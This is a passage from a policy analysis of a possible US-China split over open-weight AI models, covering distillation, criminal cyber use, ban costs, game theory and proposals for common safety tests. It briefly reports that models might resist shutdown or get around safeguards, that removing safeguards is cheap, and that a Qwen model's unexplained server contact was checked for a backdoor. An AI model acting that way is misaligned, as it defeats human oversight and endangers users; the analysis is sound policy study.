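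The committees also claim that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Account records cannot establish this, because they are evidence only that somebody collected the answers. Measuring how much the answers helped would require training the same model with and without them.

A rough calculation suggests that distillation could matter most in the later stages of training. The committees' letter to Anysphere alleged millions of interactions through fraudulent accounts, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. If there were ten million, with 2,000 tokens each, they would total 20 billion tokens. That is well under 1% of the many trillions of tokens developers use in the long first stage of training. But developers use far less text in the later stages, when a model learns to answer questions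 and carry out tasks, so 20 billion tokens of good answers could help a great deal there.

The committees accept that distillation can be a legitimate way to develop AI, but object to fraud, proxy networks and breaches of a company's terms of service. They recommend giving American open-weight developers "lawful access" to the best American models for training, which Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues in his Atlantic Council article that governments should regulate "conduct, not code", which here means prosecuting fraud and the theft of trade secrets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a similar distinction, saying that "open source is not open season on American IP".

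Even if every accusation is true, a ban on using Chinese models would do little to stop distillation. Chinese developers get the answers through accounts with American companies, so those companies have to catch them by checking who their customers are and watching for suspicious bulk use. Congress is also considering a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*. The committees also raised the problem of American data-labelling companies supplying training data to Chinese developers, which Washington could address directly.

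A ban would stop Americans from rewarding developers that cheat, but that reward is small because a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself usually pays the developer nothing.

### Criminals with powerful open weights

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, for finding network weaknesses.

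Newer models could do more damage. The committees also cite an American AI developer's report that Z.ai's latest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but five months is close to six, and Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's lag in cyber at six to seven months. The more serious problem is that anyone can now download a model with abilities that seemed too dangerous to sell in the spring. The committees estimate that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

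An American ban would probably not have protected the South Korean banks. The attacker could have downloaded a DeepSeek model from another country or used an existing copy. Defenders, however, would probably obey the ban. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in under a ban.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops this objection. He argues that people who lose access to open models will find unofficial copies, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules. Governments would then know less about who was using the models and for what.

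Gomes supports this with a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. People evaded restrictions in both cases, but that doesn't show the restrictions had no effect. At about $30,000 each, the smuggled chips would number about 5,000, far fewer than the largest American data centres contain. The survey is also weak evidence about criminals, because it concerns employees' use of AI at work.

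Restrictions could also work by making crime more expensive. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes even in compressed form, so running the model would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rented for $2.50 an hour, that would cost at least $45 an hour. Few criminals own that much hardware, so many would have to rent it or use someone else's hosted copy. A hosting company could then look for signs of an attack and cut off the customers responsible. Smaller models are harder to control because people can run them at home, but they are usually less capable.

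Governments might also act before criminal hacking became catastrophic, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts. The same essay describes bioterrorism as scarier, but cites the incompetence of most bioterrorists as some reassurance. A capable AI model might make up for that incompetence. A government that waited for the first disaster would also be too late to recall the weights. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose a rigorous risk assessment before deciding how openly to release a model.

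Only the developer or Beijing can stop the release of a Chinese model. Some Chinese companies have reduced their models' offensive abilities, and having foreign customers may have given them another reason to do so. If the United States stopped using Chinese models altogether, it would have less influence over what their developers publish.

### Whether a longer lead would buy time for safety

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and find a flaw that will take three months to fix. They can stop, fix it and still be five months ahead. If their lead were only two months, they would have to choose between fixing the flaw and staying ahead.

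Some controls probably lengthen the US lead. FDD (2025) argues that restrictions on advanced chips, memory and technical know-how raise China's costs and delay its most advanced AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from building highly competitive models. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips with more efficient designs.

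But a longer lead won't necessarily go towards safety. FDD suggests using the time to expand allied supplies of components, tighten enforcement and deploy American AI faster than China can deploy its own, none of which is safety research. American companies also compete with each other. If OpenAI were a year ahead of Moonshot but only a month ahead of Anthropic, it would still fall behind Anthropic by pausing development for three months. The extra time would help only if a law or an agreement kept American companies from racing each other.

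The race with China may also be less close than Washington thinks. Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to practical use. As Chan (2026) told Congress in April, they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This is only partly reassuring, because individual Chinese companies may still pursue AGI, and a model can be dangerous well before it reaches that level.

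A more practical benefit of the lead is early warning. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed American model, defenders have a few months to prepare before anyone can download something similar. Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in May, and the committee wants federal agencies to use models like it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. If the gap in cyber capabilities grew from five months to eight, banks and hospitals would have three more months to do the same.

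That is a reasonable argument for controls on chips and for stopping unauthorised distillation, both of which can slow Chinese developers down. A ban on downloading Chinese models would hardly lengthen the lead, because their developers could keep training them. It might deprive those developers of some improvements made by American users, but American developers would also lose the chance to learn from Chinese work. Just Security argues that chip controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because so many people around the world adapt and improve open models.

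### Who would pay for separation

Large American companies could probably manage without Chinese models. They can afford American closed models, and most could adapt an open-weight model from Google, OpenAI or Nvidia for simple tasks. Researchers would lose more, especially those who study the internals of the strongest open-weight models, but many could continue their work with American ones.

Start-ups would have a harder time. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the committees' report. In August, 60% of American requests on the model marketplace OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures could "drastically understate" total use because they leave out companies that run models privately. Y Combinator predicts in its letter that denying start-ups these models would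 be a "tax on intelligence", raising their costs while foreign competitors kept their access.

These figures probably exaggerate what a ban would cost. The 30-fold difference is a maximum, and it compares prices for online access, not the cost of running a model on one's own hardware. A start-up that spends $2,000 a month on a Chinese model could end up paying $60,000, but it would more likely switch to a cheaper American open-weight model and accept somewhat worse results. Y Combinator's survey of founders also counted American open-weight models, which a ban on Chinese ones would not affect.

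Still, the committees concluded that no American open-weight model yet competes with the Chinese ones on both cost and quality, which makes it hard to argue that separation would do little harm today. If they are right, the government should develop the alternative before it takes away the Chinese models. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, recommend stronger support for American open models and incentives for companies to use permissive licences. Safety is another reason to support American models, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls for making safer open-weight models a national priority.

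How much separation would hurt other countries depends on how hard Washington presses them to join in. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs, according to research that Gomes cites. Countries without these chips can download small models and run them on ordinary servers. If Washington pressed them to give up Chinese models, many would become more dependent on American companies, and some would refuse. Brookings warns that bans also invite retaliation, and compares a ban on Chinese models to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars.

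### Which controls still work after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can no longer control who has them, but they can still influence where people run the model and what they use it for.

| Control | Effect on models already published | Effect on future models |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for weights | None on existing copies | Strong if the developer's own government requires it |
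| Ban on private downloads | Deters mainly law-abiding users | The same |
| Rules for hosting companies | Strong for large models, weak for small ones | The same |
| Government purchasing rules | Strong for agencies and contractors | The same |
| Limits on computing power | Weak, except for very heavy use | Can slow down training |
| Checks on distillation | None | Can slow the later stages of training |

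Hosting companies are a useful point of control because few people can run the largest models themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that it is better to act through the companies that provide access to models than through export controls. A government could require hosting companies to verify large customers and cut off those who carry out attacks. The CNAS report proposes security testing guidelines for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, and a published government assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

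Lawfare discusses making American companies liable simply for hosting a Chinese model. This could be counterproductive, because the companies would probably drop the models and some customers would then use a host in China, which could read everything those customers typed. American officials would also have more trouble monitoring misuse on a Chinese host.

Purchasing rules are easier to enforce, because a government can decide what it buys and ask contractors what they use. The committees' proposed bill of materials would help, since a contractor may not know which model a piece of software contains. Export controls on American open-weight models would be a poor choice. Just Security explains that they would require developers to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

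Gomes wants to add controls to chips. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of what it ran, or block large jobs that nobody had authorised. Governments could then allow people to share weights but still detect some dangerous uses. This is a long-term idea because the many chips already in use lack these features. Monitoring private computing would also threaten civil liberties. Gomes thinks the system would probably need an international institution somewhat like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Washington and Beijing would both have to take part, so a split would make it much harder to set up.

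### Beijing's reasons for separation

Chinese officials could make most of the same arguments about American AI. They can't rule out a backdoor in an American model whose training data is secret. Washington has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and in June it showed that it could cut off a closed model overnight. A criminal can use Kimi K3 against a hospital in Chengdu as easily as one in Ohio. Beijing may therefore be sincere when it cites misuse and loss of control as reasons for its draft export catalogue, even if it also wants leverage.

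China needs American models less than it once did, because its own are good enough for most of the practical uses its policymakers care about. But in a split, Chinese developers would lose foreign users, who improve their models and spread their reputation. Developers that rely on American chips in foreign data centres would also have trouble training new models. So Beijing has good reasons to want control over its best technology and to stop relying on American suppliers, but much weaker reasons to cut Chinese models off from the rest of the world.

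A split would protect China from another American cut-off, but Chinese hospitals would still be exposed to misuse of model weights that are already public. It could also leave the Chinese government without warning if an American AI agent escaped.

### Targeted limits or a full split

The risks of hidden flaws and dependence are good reasons to keep Chinese models out of weapons, government networks and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, to make companies disclose which models they use, and to pay for an American alternative. Concern about distillation supports account checks and prosecutions. The threat from criminals supports tests before release and duties for hosting companies, whichever country a model comes from. Early warning is a further reason for some chip controls. These measures would leave ordinary companies and researchers free to use Chinese models.

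A case for a full split would need much stronger premises. Chinese models would have to contain hidden flaws that make them unsafe even in everyday software, which nobody has shown. Separation would also have to keep dangerous weights away from criminals, but it cannot recall existing copies or stop a Chinese developer from publishing new ones. And allies would have to be able to give up Chinese models without too much hardship before the United States has a comparable replacement to offer.

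The argument about the American lead could change this assessment most. If separation extended that lead by a year and American developers reliably used the time for safety work, the benefit might outweigh the lost research and contacts. But chip controls and measures against distillation could provide much of that time without a split, and American companies don't yet have a binding agreement to use it for safety.

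## Under what conditions a split can be avoided

A split could happen even if neither government wanted one. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that such dilemmas arise because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Each state therefore has to protect itself, and many of the ways it can do so make other states less safe.

Suppose Washington stops Chinese companies from renting American chips because it fears AI-assisted attacks on the US power grid. Officials in Beijing can see the restriction but not the motive. If they decide that Washington wants to hold China back, they may stop Chinese developers from publishing weights, and Washington could then conclude that China is preparing for a conflict.

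Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they have little to lose from being exploited and little to gain from exploiting others. Large benefits from mutual cooperation also help, as does each state's expectation that the other will cooperate. He thought the security dilemma was milder when defence had the advantage over attack, and when states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart is easier with coastal forts, which cannot be used to invade, than with tanks, which can either guard a border or cross it.

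Like a tank, AI can be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds flaws in software helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to break in.

### Two simple games

Jervis used simple games to show when cooperation is likely. In the two games below, the American and Chinese governments each decide whether to keep exchange open or restrict it, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative scores show how good each outcome is for one government, and the other faces the same scores.

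| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay open | 3 | 4 |
| It restricts and the other stays open | 4 | 3 |
| It stays open and the other restricts | 0 | 0 |
| Both restrict | 1 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each country scores higher by restricting, whatever the other does. If China stays open, the United States scores 4 by restricting and 3 by staying open. If China restricts, the United States scores 1 by restricting and 0 by staying open. The Chinese government can reason the same way, so both governments restrict and each score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had stayed open.

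Openness can last if the game repeats every year. Suppose each government stays open until the other restricts, and then restricts permanently. A government that restricts first gains 1 that year, because it scores 4 instead of 3. It loses 2 in every later year, because it scores 1 instead of 3. Let *w* be the weight it gives to next year's score compared with this year's. Staying open is at least as good if

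1 ≤ 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ + … = 2*w* / (1 − *w*)

This is true when *w* is one third or more.

That bar is harder to meet than it seems, because the weight also has to reflect the chance that the arrangement survives. Leaders and their values change, which Jervis saw as a difference between states and the individuals in such games. If a government values next year at 90% of this year but sees only a one-in-three chance that the arrangement will outlast an election, its weight is 0.3, which is too low. A belief that AI will soon give one country a decisive lead would also lower the weight, since later rounds would hardly matter.

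Slow detection makes cooperation harder too. If a government can restrict secretly for two years before the other responds, it scores 4 twice, and *w* has to be at least 0.58, or 0.69 if the secrecy lasts three years. A threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts the country that retaliates. If retaliation instead means that both governments restrict for one year and then reopen, *w* has to be at least 0.5.

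The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, a government that restricts alone scores 3, less than the 4 it gets when both stay open. It would therefore restrict only if it feared that the other was about to.

Let *p* be the chance that the other government stays open. Staying open scores 4*p* on average, while restricting scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so staying open is better if *p* is more than two thirds. A government that sees an 80% chance of the other staying open expects 3.2 from staying open and 2.8 from restricting. If it sees a 60% chance, it expects 2.4 from staying open and 2.6 from restricting, so it restricts, even though it would prefer both countries to stay open.

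A good fallback can lower the confidence a country needs to stay open. Suppose a country that stays open alone scores 1 instead of 0, because it has strong models of its own or has kept copies of the other side's weights. Staying open is then the better choice if *p* is more than one half. But strong domestic models also make a split easier to bear. If they raise the score for mutual restriction from 2 to 3, the threshold returns to two thirds. The American open-weight programme that the House committees want could therefore make Washington more relaxed about Chinese models or more willing to do without them.

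### Which game fits the facts

The prisoner's dilemma fits chips and the best closed models fairly well. American companies have kept downloading Chinese weights despite Washington's chip controls, so the United States has come close to the score of 4 that a country gets for restricting alone. In July, Uren expected the administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American frontier models (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). That would also be an attempt to gain from restricting alone.

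Open-weight models look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that restricts them hurts itself. An American ban would raise costs for American start-ups, and Chinese developers would lose their foreign users if China stopped publication. China's response to American chip controls also fits a stag hunt better. If fear of retaliation had kept both sides open, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, China would probably have answered the controls by restricting its models, but Chinese companies kept publishing weights through four years of them. Beijing seems to have allowed this because it suited China, not because it feared American retaliation.

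A country that stays open alone would probably score well above the 0 it gets in the stag hunt. If Beijing blocked every American model, for example, Americans could still use Chinese weights.

Still, each government has given the other reasons to lose confidence. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws in them allow American surveillance. The authorities had quietly tolerated Chinese researchers using American models through overseas proxies. The US State Department has told its embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models.

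### What the games leave out

Both games treat each government as a single player with fixed preferences, but a government's view of openness can change without any move by the other side. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Beijing loosens control of technology companies when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. It cracked down on them from 2020 to late 2022, then relaxed after ChatGPT showed how far ahead American developers were. DeepSeek's success restored the leadership's confidence, but the weak economy is a reason to keep supporting growth, so its next policy change is hard to predict. If Beijing did restrict open weights, the cause might be Chinese success, and Washington could easily mistake the restriction for a hostile move.

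The Chinese government doesn't seem to have decided how much openness it wants. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks officials will limit open releases only when risks they cannot otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Several Chinese experts told him they expect American developers to encounter new dangers first, since the best Chinese models are about six months behind. An accident in the United States could therefore lead both governments to restrict AI, even if neither had exploited the other.

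Companies have their own reasons to open or close models, and Alibaba did not need an order from Beijing to do either. It kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own service, and Webster thinks the most likely reason is that it wants customers to use its huge cloud business. With Qwen3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest models but, like Moonshot, asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue.

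In the United States, restrictions could benefit particular companies while hurting the country as a whole. MacCarthy warns that officials may want to protect American AI companies from cheap Chinese rivals. Officials might then judge restrictions by how they affect OpenAI rather than a start-up that relies on Qwen.

### Restraint by Chinese developers

In autumn 2026 several Chinese developers limited what their models could do or how they released them. For cybersecurity, Tencent trained its Hy4 model only on defensive material, such as how to find and fix flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems (Sunil and Baptista, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Reuters). Tencent's own specialists did the safety testing. When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said it planned to publish the weights and system cards, which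 document a model's testing, in the coming days (Tencent 2026).

Moonshot also removed dangerous cyber material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that this lowered the model's cyber performance by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal benchmark, up from its predecessor's 33. If the 9.5-point drop was measured on the same benchmark, the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement the model would otherwise have made. Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also made the model better at cybersecurity.

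Moonshot published those weights on 5 November, although the model was only three points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the highest cyber score of any open-weight model and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. So the filtering did little to make the model harmless or to solve Jervis's problem of telling defence from attack. But because the weights are public, outside researchers can at least check how easily fine-tuning undoes the filtering.

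Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest Qwen flagship model. In December, DeepSeek published a policy that could lead it to do the same. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek will assess each area separately. The conditions below come from TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and a fuller account by the business site Inc. Russia.

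| The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the standard checks |
| At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Further analysis and safeguards, plus approval by an internal ethics committee |
| At least equal to the best closed models | Documented evidence that it is safely below the company's "red lines" |

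DeepSeek will test models without the protective filters of its online service, since the downloadable weights come without them. But the documentation for the top tier is internal, so outsiders would have to trust the company's judgement. The tiers also depend on what competitors have released, so a model in the top tier today could be in the middle tier next year simply because an American company had released something more powerful.

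American companies had already taken similar steps, as Anthropic did by keeping Mythos Preview out of general release.

### Shared caution or another barrier

Most of this looks like shared caution. A model without attack training is weaker for users in both Shanghai and Chicago, and DeepSeek's tiers depend on what a model can do, not on who wants to download it. China's official view of the risks has also moved closer to American developers' view. In September, a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist shutdown, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

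Ding and Anderson connect the changes to the Commerce Ministry's October proposal to ban exports of AI attack tools. The proposal can explain only part of the changes, because developers select training data well before they release a model. Hy4 came out 19 days after the proposal, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, so both companies had almost certainly started filtering before the proposal. They might still have anticipated it, since the ministry had been meeting AI companies since the summer.

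Charles Li of TeamT5, a group that tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber abilities as strategic assets. If so, the government may want to keep them for itself and out of foreign hands. Outsiders can't yet rule this out, because they don't know what Chinese developers privately supply to the state. They also don't know what American developers privately supply to the US government.

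Withheld weights are harder to interpret than reduced abilities. Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep its flagship model closed, and it was still releasing the weights of smaller models in December. The closed flagship would become a barrier between blocs if Alibaba gave its weights to customers in China or in WAICO countries but refused them to everyone else.

The restraint is also recent and uneven. In August, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners and warned organisations about flaws, but it published the weights the same month. Actualno also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

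### The same tests for every model

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes that all models should pass the same safety tests before release, whichever country they come from. A neutral standards body would set safety requirements covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test each model and certify those that passed. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to confirm that foreign open-weight models were certified before hosting them.

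The United States could start certifying models without China's agreement, but it would probably need a new law, because the federal testing that President Trump ordered in June is voluntary. Chinese developers would have a reason to take part if they wanted American hosts to carry their models. Beijing would have to agree only if the two countries wanted to accept each other's certificates.

Auditors could check an open-weight model by downloading it and repeating the tests. A host could then confirm that its copy is the certified version by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints. But fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, and Hugging Face holds far too many derivatives to audit individually. The tests would therefore have to include attempts to remove the original model's safeguards, and a model could pass only if it remained safe enough afterwards. Closed models would be harder to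 check, since auditors would need the developer's help.

The proposal would fail if either government used the tests to exclude the other's companies. Washington could add questions about Taiwan, for example, or Beijing could fail models that discuss Tiananmen Square. MacCarthy's own enforcement rule is weak here because it singles out foreign open-weight models. To avoid discriminating by nationality, hosts would have to require the same certificate for Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

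Applying the tests evenly could restrict developers in both countries. If the standards body barred open release for any model within five points of Mythos 5 on the relevant cyber benchmark, Moonshot could not have published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and neither Meta nor Nvidia could publish an equally capable model.

### A technical track on open-weight risks

Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made a more modest proposal in The Wire China in June. American and Chinese experts would meet regularly to discuss the risks of open-weight models, with advice from the leading developers in each country. The experts could later write shared standards for high-risk models and agree on abilities that no developer should release.

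Only the two governments would have to agree, and they would not need a treaty. The Super Intelligence Dialogue they set up in September could host the group. Both countries already test open models. CAISI does so in the United States, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has examined 15 Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks. China's internet regulator has also urged open-model developers to look harder for security flaws.

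Loke and Casper think open weights are a good place to start because researchers anywhere can download a model and check whether it meets a standard. A recent case supports them. Cohere Labs, an AI research group, found that locally run copies of an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a short line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. This could easily have become a spying scandal. But Colville reports that several security companies reproduced the behaviour and judged it more likely to be an accident than a backdoor, although none could rule one out. One of them, Zenity Labs, looked for a trigger that would suggest a deliberate backdoor and found none.

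The disadvantage is that outsiders can check the weights only after publication, when nobody can recall them. Evaluators could find a problem earlier if the developer gave them access before release, but a Chinese company may not want to give that access to an American agency. If more companies follow Alibaba and keep their flagship models closed, evaluators will also have fewer of the most capable models to examine.

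Loke and Casper admit that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. The group could reduce that temptation by starting with problems that neither side gains from leaving unsolved. One candidate is identifying which model an attacker used, for which Werbach (2025) proposes a digital fingerprint in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. After an attack with a modified Chinese model, investigators could identify the model without assuming that China had launched the attack. The group would break down if either government cancelled its meetings whenever trade talks went badly.

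### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build their most advanced AI together. Leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge, and both governments would put their AI investment into the combined laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without machines to run it.

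The argument for a joint laboratory starts from the fact that a model is software, so one country can give the other a copy and keep its own. If both always had the best model, neither could use a lead to dominate the other. But a promise alone to share would not be credible, because either country could hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret. If the joint laboratory always had the world's best models, each country would know that it was getting the best available.

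A joint US-China laboratory would change the prisoner's dilemma itself, because restricting alone would no longer bring an advantage. It would not fully solve the problem of secrecy, because each government would still need to know that the other had no better laboratory hidden, and the technology for tracking large amounts of computing power is still immature. The arrangement would also fail if Anthropic or Google, working openly and legally, overtook the joint laboratory.

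Both governments, the companies and their investors would have to agree to the laboratory, and probably Congress too, since it would have to approve the money. Washington would also have to reverse its chip policy, because splitting computing power equally would give China far more than the November rule lets Chinese companies rent without a licence. If the two governments trusted each other enough to do this, they would have little need for the laboratory as protection against each other.

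The common tests are the most promising of these proposals, because one country can start them alone and they address dangers that exist even without a rivalry. The technical track would make the tests more useful by helping each country understand the other's results. The joint laboratory is unlikely under present conditions.

### If the talks produce little

Sceptics such as Chris McGuire doubt that current relations allow much more than September's agreement to keep talking and warn each other of incidents. Even MacCarthy, who wants common tests, suggested starting by exchanging information, without expecting an agreement. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, were more hopeful that President Trump's liking for deals could produce one on AI safety, but they expected difficult negotiations. Any commitments would have to be verifiable, which they thought would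 probably mean tracking the use of computing power.

A deeper obstacle, according to Werbach, is that many dangerous uses of AI are valuable to armies and intelligence agencies. Neither country is likely to give up its ability to find secret software flaws or disrupt an enemy's systems, which makes a broad agreement on cyber weapons very unlikely. The obstacle matters less for open-weight models, because a government can keep an attack tool for itself and still not want criminals to download one.

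A split might be avoided even if the sceptics are right about agreements, because no agreement protects the current exchange of open-weight models. Companies publish the models and foreigners download them because both benefit. For this to continue, Beijing would have to keep approving most open releases automatically, and Washington would have to limit its bans to sensitive uses and not punish partner countries that choose Chinese models. Both governments can do this without an agreement.

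Each government can also reassure the other by acting alone. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States pay to fix flaws in widely used open-source software. The fixes would protect Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, and would be hard to mistake for preparations for an attack. Publishing the test results behind a restriction would also help, because the other government could check whether the restriction was based on the model's capabilities.

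A serious attack using an open-weight model is the most likely way for this to fail. Both governments might then restrict weights within weeks, with good reason. If they restricted only models above a stated level of ability, from any country, the two countries could keep exchanging other models. If each banned the other's models instead, reopening would be much harder. In the stag hunt, each would have to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would reopen too, and the attack would have just given both reasons for doubt.
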